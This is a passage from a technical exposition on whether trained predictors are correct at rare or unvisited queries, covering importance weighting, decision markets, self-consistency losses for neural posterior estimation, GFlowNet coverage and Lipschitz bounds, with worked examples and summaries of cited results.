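An engineer who cannot change how often queries come up can instead multiply the loss on each example by 1/π(x). The average excess loss becomes

Σₓ π(x) × [1/π(x)] × KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x)) = Σₓ KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x))

where the sum covers the queries with positive weight. Each of them now counts equally. If the reweighted excess loss is ε′, no divergence at any of these queries can exceed ε′, however rare the query is. Multiplying by λ(x)/π(x) instead gives the average over deployment, provided that training gives positive probability to everything deployment can produce. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) imposes the same condition on the two distributions.

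Neither factor changes the best answer to a query that already had positive weight. Reweighting affects which errors remain when training is imperfect, and it is correct only on average. In a million draws, the flood query has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case a factor of one million has no effect. It has a 37% chance of appearing once and a 26% chance of appearing at least twice, which gives it at least double its intended weight.

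Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give the variance of the factor λ(x)/π(x) as Σₓ λ(x)²/π(x) − 1. If the flood query makes up 1% of deployment, its factor is 10,000 and the variance is about 100. They tested reweighting on a two-dimensional classification task, with training and target points drawn from different pairs of Gaussian clusters. Learning succeeded fairly quickly when the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, but at 0.3 times the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points. For single Gaussians, the variance is finite only if the training width is more than about 0.71 times the target width. Below that, a few extreme points can have factors so large that they outweigh all the others.

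*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, reweighting needs about e^KL(λ‖π) draws. If deployment consisted only of the flood query, this would be one million, as expected. The rule can mislead when the density ratio varies greatly between queries. If half of deployment were the flood query and the other half a very common query, the formula would give about 500, but 500 draws have only a 0.05% chance of including the flood query. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the full theorem, whose error bound has an extra term for cases where the logarithm of the ratio is far above its average.

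### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

Research on decision markets found the same need for positive probability when the forecasters are human. In a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, experts forecast the outcome of each available action, and a decision maker then chooses an action. Only the forecast for that action can be scored, because nobody observes what the other actions would have caused.

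Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market probabilities of a profit are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because their wind forecast matches the market's. But if the expert reports solar honestly and claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects a reward of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

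This expert gains from a false forecast because the forecast changes which action the company tests. The bus network's training queries come from a fixed distribution regardless of its answers, so a wrong answer about fog doesn't improve its score.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a rule which always picks a definite action cannot give even a single expert a strict incentive to forecast every action honestly. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result to markets, showing that strict incentives require the decision maker to give every action a positive probability, whatever the forecasts are. Their proof resembles the argument about fog. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never choose, any report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it cannot match both experts' beliefs.

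They also prove the converse. If every action has positive probability, the decision maker can divide a strictly proper score by the probability of the chosen action. The expected reward is then the same as if every action had its own market and observed outcome. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If the assistant might pick any question and divides its score by the chance of picking it, students have no reason to neglect the questions that are unlikely to be graded.

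A single expert is a partial exception, because the decision maker can give an action probability zero after some forecasts without removing the expert's incentive to be honest. But every such forecast has others arbitrarily close to it that require every action to have positive probability. Under suitable preferences, a decision maker who wants only a recommendation can avoid randomizing by using a scoring rule that rewards one expert for naming the best action, without asking for honest forecasts about the rest.

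*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities also make rewards in decision markets highly variable and expose the decision maker to large losses. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show that the worst-case loss has no upper limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. They also work out the minimum probability that a fixed budget allows. If the largest reward is $100 before it is divided by the action's probability, and the budget is $10,000, every action needs a probability of at least 1%. The decision maker must then sometimes take bad actions, such as hiring the developer everyone expects to finish late. An engineer with a simulator can avoid this by simulating the opening of the floodgates as often as the flood query requires.

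## A Gaussian inference network tested away from its simulations

The flood query had a known target because the example was invented. Errors at rare queries are harder to detect in a real network, because checking an answer requires the exact posterior. For a few statistical models, the posterior is a simple formula. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, trained a network on one of these models and compared its answers with the formula at observations increasingly far from its training data.

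### Neural posterior estimation

They tested neural posterior estimation, which *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes as the oldest form of simulation-based inference with neural networks. It works the same way as the rain example, but with continuous quantities instead of categories. Training draws unknown parameters θ from a prior, simulates an observation x from them, and adjusts the network to reduce the log loss −ln q(θ|x), where q(θ|x) is the probability density the network assigns to θ given x.

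The observation is therefore the query, and the parameters are the answer. The training queries are the observations that the simulator produces, and their density is

π(x) = ∫ p(x|θ) p(θ) dθ

which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. A real measurement may be one that the simulator hardly ever produces, because the prior is in the wrong place or the simulator leaves something out.

*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) contrasts trained networks with MCMC. An MCMC sampler that converges returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model fits reality. A trained network may instead return something that differs from that posterior and reflects the network's training distribution and inductive bias.

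### The exact answer

The model is known as the normal-means problem. In its default version there are ten unknown means, each with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The simulator adds independent normal noise of variance 1 to each mean, so an observation is a list of ten numbers. The ten dimensions do not interact, and the posterior can be worked out for one at a time. Leaving out constants, the prior times the likelihood is

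exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2) = exp(−(θ − x/2)²) × exp(−x²/4)

The last factor does not involve θ. The one before it is proportional to a normal density in θ with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so the posterior is that density. An observation of 2 gives a posterior mean of 1, and an observation of 11 gives 5.5. The standard deviation is 0.71 in both cases.

A predictor that halved every observation and always reported a variance of 1/2 would be exactly right everywhere, so if a large network fails on this problem, the complexity of the target is not the reason.

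### What the network answered

Mishra and colleagues trained a neural spline flow on 1,024 simulated pairs of parameters and observations. This network learns to reshape a standard normal distribution into a distribution over the parameters for each observation. Training took 100 passes through the data in batches of 32, a total of 3,200 updates. They then drew test observations whose ten coordinates all lay close to a common value, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and moved that value from 0 to 11 in steps of 1. They repeated the procedure with ten networks, each trained on new data.

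The network recovered the posterior when the test observations were centred on 0 or 1, but failed completely at 2 and failed at every larger value. Its standard deviation collapsed to zero, an error of 0.71 in each dimension, and the error in its mean kept growing as the observations moved farther out. A user would therefore have received a wrong answer presented as nearly certain. The paper plots these errors without tabulating them. The axes for the mean extend to errors of about 5, and the correct mean at the farthest test point is 5.5.

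### Rare but possible observations

A normal density is positive everywhere, so the simulator gives every region some probability, and even (11, …, 11) is inside the support of the training queries. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) distinguishes such inputs from those with p(x) = 0, where the posterior itself is undefined. The network therefore fails in a region that has small but nonzero weight in the training objective.

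Each simulated coordinate has variance 2, one unit from the prior and one from the noise, so half an observation's squared distance from zero follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. About 3% of simulated observations lie at least as far from zero as (2, …, 2), whose squared distance is 40. For (3, …, 3), whose squared distance is 90, the share is about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Three percent of 1,024 is about 30 observations, and they are spread over all directions, so few lie in any one direction. Ten coordinates have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of signs, so a training set of this size is expected to contain one observation with all ten coordinates positive. The average of the ten coordinates has a variance of 0.2, so an average of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, and the probability of an average at least that large is roughly four in a million. The probability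 of an average of 3 or more is about one in 100 billion.

The training set therefore almost certainly contained no observation with an average of 2 or more, and collecting a hundred of them would take about 26 million simulations. This fits Mishra and colleagues' view that more simulation cannot correct the bias in acceptable time. Errors in this region also have very little effect on the loss. A network that gives the right mean throughout the region but a standard deviation of 0.1 diverges from the posterior by 22.5 nats per dimension, or 225 nats in total, yet this adds less than 0.001 nats to the average loss.

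Small training sets can also cause overfitting. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, points out that a network can lower its log loss without limit on a fixed set of simulated pairs by placing ever higher density at the training points. If the only simulation at x = 2 came from θ = 0.7, the network could do this by narrowing its answer around 0.7. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, also report overconfident answers when simulations are few, and reduce the overconfidence by minimizing the worst loss over a set of distributions close to the training sample. Such overfitting may have contributed to the collapse in the normal-means test, which does not separate its effect from that of low weight.

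One remedy for what *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024) calls extrapolation bias is to train on many simulations whose data resemble the real observation, which that paper discusses. *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) tests a related idea for priors with hard edges, drawing some of the simulated parameters from beyond the edge. The resulting networks did consistently better than networks trained only inside it, and a small advantage remained even when the target posterior stopped at the edge. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) adjust the summary of an unusual observation without changing the trained network, which in effect changes the query.

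### A training signal without known answers

Mishra and colleagues take a different approach, which uses real observations even though nobody knows the parameters behind them. They add a second penalty, the self-consistency loss. Schmitt, Habermann and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, had proposed it as a way to make amortized inference more efficient and accurate. It starts from Bayes' rule, rearranged:

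p(x) = p(θ) p(x|θ) / p(θ|x)

The left side does not contain θ, so the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, must be the same for every value of θ. If replacing the posterior with the network's estimate makes the ratio vary with θ, the estimate is wrong.

In the rain example, it rains on 40% of days, and fog occurs on 10% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Let q be the network's probability of rain given fog. The ratio is 0.4 × 0.1 / q for rain and 0.6 × 0.2 / (1 − q) for a dry day. The two are equal only at q = 0.25, the correct answer, where both are 0.16, the overall frequency of fog. At q = 0.01 they are 4 and 0.12. This check requires the prior and the likelihood but no record of whether it rained on any foggy morning, so it can determine the answer to a query that the cleaning script has removed from training.

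The same check works for the Gaussian network. For an observation of 2 in one dimension, the correct posterior gives a ratio of 0.104 at every θ. An answer with the right mean but half the correct standard deviation gives 0.052 at θ = 1 and 1.04 at θ = 0.

With continuous parameters, an engineer cannot check every θ. The self-consistency loss therefore takes the variance of the logarithm of the ratio over parameters drawn from a proposal distribution p_C:

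Var over θ ~ p_C of [ln p(x*|θ) + ln p(θ) − ln q(θ|x*)]

Here x* is an observation without known parameters, and training averages the variance over all such observations. The default experiment used 32 of them, drawn from a normal distribution centred on (3, …, 3) with variance 1 in each dimension. For each one, Mishra and colleagues estimated the variance from 32 parameter values drawn from the network's current posterior estimate. They also kept the ordinary log loss, because the self-consistency loss can take extreme values early on and make training unstable.

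### Where the propositions apply

The paper supports the new loss with a series of propositions, three of which concern learning the posterior. Under Proposition 1, any penalty that is lowest exactly when the ratio is constant in θ is strictly proper if the likelihood is known. The proof takes one observation x and supposes that the ratio equals a constant A, so q(θ|x) = p(x|θ)p(θ)/A. Because q is a density and must integrate to one, A must equal p(x) and q must equal the posterior. "Almost everywhere" in this proposition refers to values of θ at the given observation.

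One unlabelled observation is enough to make the exact posterior at that observation the only minimizer. Log loss on a single simulated pair lacks this property, since the best answer there is an infinitely narrow spike.

The variance loss has this property if the support of the proposal p_C includes the support of the posterior (Proposition 2). The condition matters when a posterior has separate peaks. Suppose half of the posterior probability lies around −5 and half around 5, with nothing between, and the network's estimate has only the peak at 5, at twice its correct height. The ratio is then p(x)/2 throughout that peak. If the proposal is the network's own estimate, it never samples the other peak, so the variance is zero even though the estimate misses half the probability. A neural spline flow with a Gaussian base gives every region some density, so it formally meets the condition.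 But 32 draws can easily miss a peak to which the network gives very little probability.

Proposition 3 states that the sum of the two losses is strictly proper for any distribution p* of added observations. The log loss is an average over π and the self-consistency loss is an average over p*, so minimizing their sum makes the network correct at almost every observation under π and almost every observation under p*. The proof does not extend this result to other observations. The added term has the same target for any p*, but the choice of p* affects which queries the term constrains.

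Suppose a cleaning script discards every simulation whose coordinates average more than 1, and an engineer adds unlabelled observations that all lie within one unit of (3, …, 3). The combined loss then determines the answers near (3, …, 3), which log loss alone would leave undetermined, but not the answer at (8, …, 8), which neither distribution covers.

In the experiment, π and p* are both positive everywhere, so with unlimited data log loss alone would determine almost every answer. Proposition 3 therefore cannot explain why one trained network failed and the other did not. The difference comes from finite training. If the self-consistency loss reached zero on the 32 added observations, with a proposal that met the condition of Proposition 2, the network would be exactly right on those 32. The propositions guarantee nothing about other observations that finite training missed.

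### Results beyond the added observations

The measured results were much better than this guarantee. With the self-consistency loss, the network's answers were almost perfect in up to ten dimensions, even when every coordinate of the observation was 11, which is eight standard deviations from the centre of the added observations. Errors were larger in 100 dimensions but still well below those of the standard network. Four added observations were enough for a clear improvement, but the large gains required the added observations to be centred at least slightly away from the simulated data, at 1 or more.

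The target in this model is unusually easy to extrapolate because the posterior mean is a linear function of the observation and the variance is constant. A network that smoothly continues the pattern it learned around 3 will be nearly right at 11, although neither loss includes the assumption that the pattern continues.

Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on real data, the annual number of air passengers from each of 15 European countries to the United States. They enforced the identity on the data of 4, 8 or all 15 countries, and compared the answers for all 15 with those from a long MCMC run. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

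| Countries used for the identity | Intercept | Effect of previous year | Effect of debt | Effect of GDP | Log of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.119 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.102 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.170 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

Some of the benefit may have carried over to countries outside the chosen group, but the errors became small for all five parameters only when the group included every country. With four countries, the error for the noise parameter hardly fell. A further comparison enforced the identity only on simulated data, as Schmitt and colleagues had done. For four of the five parameters this was worse than using no identity at all. The error for the noise parameter was 0.459, compared with 0.227 for the standard network and 0.016 when the identity covered the real data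 of all 15 countries. (All three networks in this comparison trained on 40,960 simulations, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

Kucharský and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, found a similar pattern when they used such networks to estimate p(x). In a 20-dimensional Gaussian model, they enforced the identity on 32 datasets centred on 5. The estimates were nearly perfect for new datasets centred on 5 and had a small error for those centred on 8. In a comparison of two Gaussian models, enforcing the identity on data shifted by 3 left some bias at a shift of 6. They also enforced the identity on response times from 10 of 17 people, and the network's errors were slightly larger for the other 7. In these tests, accuracy declined gradually outside the data used to enforce the identity, but it was usually still better there than when training did not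 enforce the identity.

### When the likelihood is learned too

All three propositions assume a known likelihood. Many simulators can produce data but cannot compute how probable a given dataset is, so engineers train a second network to estimate the likelihood. The self-consistency loss then compares two learned functions, which can agree even when both are wrong.

In a simple counterexample from Mishra and colleagues, the posterior network always returns the prior, and the likelihood network returns a value that does not depend on θ. The prior cancels in the ratio, which leaves a constant, so the self-consistency loss is zero. For an observation of 2, this posterior network returns a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the correct values are 1 and 1/2. More generally, the loss is zero for any posterior that follows from the learned likelihood by Bayes' rule, even if that likelihood is wrong.

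Training therefore needs another loss to tie the likelihood network to the simulator. When log loss was used for this in the normal-means test, the self-consistency loss still reduced the error in the posterior mean. But the standard deviation, previously too small, was now too large. Kucharský and colleagues found that the gains were inconsistent when the likelihood was learned. They suggest that the likelihood network must be accurate near the true posterior, which is hard to ensure because the true posterior is unknown.

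### Identities that training does not enforce

Correct probabilities satisfy many identities besides Bayes' rule, and an engineer could turn those into penalties in the same way. Such a penalty constrains only the queries that training applies it to, and it needs some other source of information about the values involved.

The bus network can illustrate both conditions. Suppose fog occurs on 16% of mornings and makes the bus late 70% of the time. Three correct probabilities are then linked by the product rule:

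P(fog and late) = P(fog) × P(late given fog), or 0.112 = 0.16 × 0.7

Suppose ordinary training examples determine some of these probabilities but never ask about lateness given fog.

| Determined by ordinary examples | Product rule enforced for fog? | Possible answers for P(late given fog) |
|---|---|---|
| P(fog) and P(fog and late) | Yes | Only 0.7 |
| P(fog) and P(fog and late) | No | Any |
| P(fog) only | Yes | Any, if P(fog and late) changes to match |

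In the second row, the network can output 0.01 for the probability of a late bus given fog, although its other two outputs imply 0.7. The loss doesn't compare these three outputs, even if training enforces the product rule for snow, rain and sun. In the third row, the network can also output 0.01 if it outputs 0.0016 for the probability of fog and a late bus together. Its outputs are then coherent but wrong, as in the counterexample with a learned likelihood.

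### Training on one dataset after another

An identity can also stop constraining a query when training moves to other data. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) first trained networks on simulations, then dropped the log loss and applied the self-consistency loss to one real dataset after another. In a linear regression test with ten groups of data, the final network had lost much of its accuracy on the earlier groups and did worse than the network trained only on simulations. They explain that the loss does not explicitly constrain the network on earlier data, so each update can overwrite what it had learned.

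Keeping a small sample of the earlier observations in training largely prevented this. In the regression test, one set of 100 observations from each group was enough, and the resulting network was the most accurate of those trained on the whole sequence. Results on the air passenger data were similar. In a third test, on response times from psychology experiments, little forgetting occurred even without the stored observations. The researchers suggest that these datasets were so similar that training on one also kept the answers to the others accurate.

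## A generative flow network that never visits one outcome

Like the self-consistency loss, generative flow networks (GFlowNets) need a prior and a likelihood but no recorded answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names them as a way to approximate posteriors. A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of random choices. Training adjusts the probabilities of these choices so that the network produces each object with probability proportional to its reward, a given positive number. In one application, described in *Trajectory balance* (2022), the objects are molecules assembled from building blocks, and the reward is an estimate of how strongly each molecule binds to a target protein.

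To approximate a posterior, an engineer sets the reward to the prior times the likelihood. On a foggy morning in the rain example, the rewards are 0.04 for rain and 0.12 for a dry day, so a network that samples outcomes in proportion to their rewards gives rain the correct probability, 0.25. The engineer doesn't have to add up the rewards first, which is useful when there are too many objects to list. For example, *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) applies the method to causal structure.

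### The trajectory-balance loss

A trajectory is a complete sequence of choices, from an empty object to a finished one. Whitammer and colleagues give each trajectory τ that ends in object x the penalty

L(τ) = (ln [Z × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ|x))])²

Here P_F(τ) is the probability that the network makes exactly these choices, and R(x) is the reward for object x. Z is a single learned number that estimates the total reward of all objects. P_B(τ|x) divides an object's reward among the routes that lead to it. For instance, the same set of three cards can be built in six orders. If there is only one route, P_B is 1.

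Suppose the penalty is zero on every trajectory, so that Z × P_F(τ) equals R(x) × P_B(τ|x). Summing over all trajectories to x gives Z × P(x) = R(x). Summing that over all objects gives Z = ΣR(x), because the probabilities sum to one. Each object therefore has probability R(x)/ΣR(x), as intended.

The last sum includes every object, so the proof needs zero penalty everywhere. Whitammer and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for a training policy with full support, which gives every complete trajectory a positive probability of appearing in training. They give the same condition for two earlier GFlowNet losses, flow matching and detailed balance. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), the trajectory-balance loss has a unique global minimum for any fixed P_B, but this also depends on which trajectories the loss covers.

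### Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4

In this example, a generative flow network has four possible outcomes, a, b, c and d, with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and one route to each. The total reward is 10, so the correct probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The training policy never visits d.

Zero loss on the other three requires P(a) = 1/Z, P(b) = 2/Z and P(c) = 3/Z. These add up to 6/Z, which cannot exceed 1, so Z must be at least 6. The remaining probability, 1 − 6/Z, goes to d.

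| Learned Z | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | P(d) | Loss on visited outcomes | Loss on d, if visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 600 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0 | 25.0 |

Every row has zero training loss. Training fixes the ratios among the visited outcomes but not their absolute probabilities, so b is always twice as likely as a, whatever the probability of a. A network that never visits d can therefore also assign the wrong probability to a, even though it visits a constantly.

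The final value of P(d) depends on where training starts. Suppose the network keeps a score for each outcome and computes the probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. All scores start at zero, and training resets Z to its best value after every small step. The gradient of the loss with respect to d's score is then always zero, so that score doesn't change. The other three scores continue to sum to zero while their exponentials approach the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Training ends with P(d) = 0.23 and Z = 7.8, and would end there even if d had a reward of 4,000. If d's score started at 3 instead, training would end with P(d) = 0.86.

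GFlowNets usually train on objects sampled from their own policy or a more random version of it. Training can then reach any outcome with positive probability, but the chance of reaching it can be tiny. If P(d) is one in a million and the other three outcomes have zero loss, the average loss over the network's own samples is only 0.00018, even though P(d) is too low by 0.4.

### Exploration and missing labels

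Log loss, by contrast, would drive P(d) to zero if a filter removed d from a set of recorded outcomes, as it did for cancelled buses in sunny weather. That result is the row with Z = 6. Trajectory balance can be satisfied by any Z of 6 or more because it compares each visited outcome with its reward and learns the total separately.

The two methods also need different repairs. To train the bus network on fog, somebody has to record or simulate buses in fog. The flow network's gap exists because training never visited d, even though the reward function returns 4 for d whenever it is evaluated. The penalty on d is (ln [(Z − 6)/4])², which is zero only at Z = 10, so including d in training determines all four probabilities.

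Fixing Z at 10 would also give P(d) = 0.4 without a visit to d, because the probabilities must add up to one. With two unvisited outcomes, fixing Z would determine only their combined probability. But fixing Z means computing the total reward, which the engineer was usually trying to avoid.

In a large space, the hard part is finding which objects training has missed. A common remedy is to mix some random choices into the network's own, but *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes how this can keep returning to a region that the network already fits well while the network misrepresents other likely regions. Its alternative is to train a second GFlowNet to look for high-reward regions that the main one has explored too little.

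A GFlowNet that answers many queries takes the query as an extra input, so training must cover the queries as well as each query's outcomes. If training covers only clear and overcast mornings, the answer for fog is undetermined, as it is under log loss, until the engineer computes the two fog rewards and trains on them.

### From a small loss to an accurate distribution

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound for imperfectly trained networks. For trajectory balance, it says that the KL divergences between the learned and target distributions, added up in both directions, are at most

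c × √(2 × C × L)

where L is half the average trajectory loss and c is the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and target probabilities of all trajectories. The coverage factor C compares each trajectory's share of those differences with its share of training, and takes the largest ratio.

In the row with Z = 8, c is 0.3 and d accounts for half of it. If training visits d 1% of the time, C is 0.5/0.01 = 50 and L is 0.0024, so the bound is 0.147. The actual sum of the divergences is 0.104. If training never visits d, L is zero but C is infinite, and the bound is what Hu and colleagues call "valid but vacuous". They also show that if coverage is bounded and several smoothness conditions hold, the expected error after T training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor set by what the network can represent.

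*Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that minimizing the trajectory balance loss brings the learned distribution closer to the target, and that this loss is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Such a bound requires the average loss to include all four outcomes. At Z = 60, the average loss over only a, b and c is zero, but the KL divergence of the learned distribution from the target is 0.55.

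*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a different guarantee. If every trajectory has a loss of at most c² (unrelated to the c above), no event's probability is wrong by more than 1 − e^(−2c). For example, a maximum loss of 0.01 limits the error to 0.18. Checking every trajectory is impractical, so the paper also derives a certificate from random samples, some drawn from the network and some from the target. With 1,000 samples from each and no loss above 0.0001, the error is at most 0.028 with 95% confidence.

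But the GFlowNet itself was meant to draw from the target. Lei and colleagues therefore offer a version that samples from a chosen subset of objects and certifies the probabilities within it. The certificate extends to the whole space if the subset holds nearly all of the reward and the learned Z is close to the subset's total reward. For a, b and c, the certificate would be correct at every Z in the table, since their relative probabilities are always right. It would not extend to d, because d holds 40% of the reward.

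The loss can also be large when the error is negligible. If a network gives the correct probability to all but one of a million equally rewarded objects, and gives that one a millionth of its correct probability, the loss on that object is 191, but the total error is about one in a million. Lei and colleagues use a similar example to explain sudden spikes in training loss when a network has to learn one new high-reward object.

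### Networks that never saw one element

da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, ran a larger version of the four-outcome problem. Their network assembled sets of six elements from a pool of 32 or 64. Each element had a utility, and a set's reward was the exponential of the sum of its elements' utilities. The training policy never added element 1.

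The policy could still reach 81.25% of the sets in the smaller pool and 90.62% in the larger, since only 6/32 and 6/64 of the sets, respectively, contain element 1. After 1,500 rounds of training on batches of 128, the network had not learned the right distribution in either case. An otherwise standard policy that sometimes chose at random succeeded in both. The network failed because the reward of every missing set contains a factor that depends on the utility of element 1, and no training example carries any information about that factor. Enlarging the pool can make the missing share of sets arbitrarily small, but it does not supply that information.

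They also prove a bound that multiplies the average loss by one plus the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far training departs from visiting all objects equally. For a policy that almost never added element 1, this divergence was about 1,200 with 32 elements and 456 with 64. For the partly random policy, it was 1.3 and 1.2.

The same paper gives the first informative statistical guarantees for GFlowNets on new trajectories, based on 30,000 training trajectories per task. These guarantees assume that the new trajectories come from the same distribution as the training ones. A policy that never adds element 1 would not add it in the evaluation either.

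### Tests that can miss the gap

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, propose a test that avoids computing the total reward. It draws small groups of objects, rescales the learned probabilities and the rewards to sum to one within each group, and averages the differences. The result had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true error when the objects were sets and 0.90 when they were sequences, and took up to a thousand times less computation.

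The proof that a zero score means a correct distribution assumes that every group of the chosen size has a positive chance of being selected. If groups are drawn only from a, b and c, the score is zero at every Z. A group of c and d would reveal the error, because at Z = 8 the network gives c 60% of the pair's probability, but c has 43% of the pair's total reward.

Other common measures do worse. One divides the average reward of the network's samples by the average reward under the target and caps the result at 100%. Two GFlowNet variants that provably sample from the wrong distribution scored 100% on both sets and multisets, while a standard network that fitted the target much better scored 93.7% on sets and 81.4% on multisets. The four-outcome network at Z = 60 would also score 100%, because it produces the highest-reward outcome too often.

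Visiting every outcome during training does not guarantee that a model learns the right probabilities either. In another experiment from the paper, a graph neural network had to choose between two graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. Its architecture could not distinguish the two choices, so the network gave each a probability of 0.5 throughout training.

### Patterns that carry over to unseen objects

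Many applications of GFlowNets rely on a network doing well on objects it has never visited. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) sets out to formalize this ability and designs tests on objects that take more steps to build than any in training. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) measures it in a space small enough for exact calculation, whose 72,296 states are graphs of up to seven nodes in two colours.

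They hid about 10% of the graphs by choosing some with at least six nodes and removing everything that could be built from them. They then trained GFlowNets on the rest and tested whether the learned probabilities ranked the hidden graphs in the right order. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks to predict the reward directly. The table gives the rank correlations with the correct order, where 1 is perfect.

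| Reward depends on | GFlowNet, all hidden graphs | Direct prediction, all hidden graphs | GFlowNet, top 100 | Direct prediction, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups of nodes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Colours of neighbouring nodes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Number of nodes of each colour | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The networks had clearly learned patterns that held beyond the training graphs, though they were much less reliable at ordering the best hidden graphs by node count. This success came from the networks' architecture and the regularity of the rewards, and the loss did not require it. Atanackovic and Bengio add that a good ranking does not indicate "the total probability mass" given to the hidden graphs. A network could order them all correctly and still give them a combined probability of 1% or 90%.

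The choice of training distribution mattered even when nothing was hidden. On the two harder rewards, networks trained on graphs from a fixed distribution, rather than on their own samples, sometimes failed badly to match the target probabilities. The rewards implied by their learned flows were still reasonable, including on hidden graphs. In simpler tests with sequences and grids, networks trained this way matched the target well.

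## Assumptions that carry a guarantee beyond the training queries

The GFlowNets that ranked hidden graphs correctly benefited from regularity in the rewards. A guarantee for unseen queries needs an explicit premise like this that connects different queries. Four premises are common: answers vary continuously with the query, they change at a limited rate, they follow an analytic function, or distant queries share a structure such as a formula or a mechanism. For yes-or-no queries, let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of "yes" that the target and the predictor give for query x.

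### Continuity

A continuous predictor with zero excess loss must match a continuous target at every point of the support. In the barometer example, the training readings are spread evenly between 980 and 1030 hectopascals. If P and Q are both continuous and differ by 0.3 at a reading of 1000, they must differ by more than 0.15 throughout some interval around 1000, which gives the predictor a positive excess loss. Continuity therefore rules out the predictor that was wrong only at whole numbers.

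The continuity argument applies only on the support of the training distribution. If the simulator never produces readings strictly between 1000 and 1010, continuity determines the answers at 1000 and 1010, but the predictor's answer can still rise smoothly to 0.99 at 1005 and fall again. When queries are separate items, such as snow, rain, sun and fog, every function of them is continuous, so assuming continuity adds no constraint.

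Standard neural networks are continuous functions of their inputs, so only the target's continuity is in doubt. The target would be discontinuous if, for example, a river spills over a levee at exactly 5 metres. The argument also holds only if the predictor minimizes the average loss exactly. Suppose the target is 0.5 and a continuous predictor matches it except for a spike at 1000 hectopascals that reaches 0.99 but is only 0.001 hectopascals wide. The spike adds less than 0.00004 nats to the average loss, so a predictor can be very close to the minimum and still be far from the target at 1000.

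### Bounded slope

A limit on the slope rules out such a spike. A function has Lipschitz constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let x be a query in training, x′ a query outside it, and d(x, x′) the distance between them. The error at x′ is at most the sum of three gaps:

|Q(x′) − P(x′)| ≤ |Q(x′) − Q(x)| + |Q(x) − P(x)| + |P(x) − P(x′)|

If the predictor and the target have Lipschitz constants L_Q and L_P, the outer two gaps are at most L_Q and L_P times the distance, so

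|Q(x′) − P(x′)| ≤ |Q(x) − P(x)| + (L_Q + L_P) · d(x, x′)

Suppose the barometer predictor is off by 0.01 at 1030 hectopascals, the top of its training range, and the constants per hectopascal are 0.03 for the predictor and 0.02 for the target.

| Reading | Distance from training | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1030 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1032 | 2 | 0.11 |
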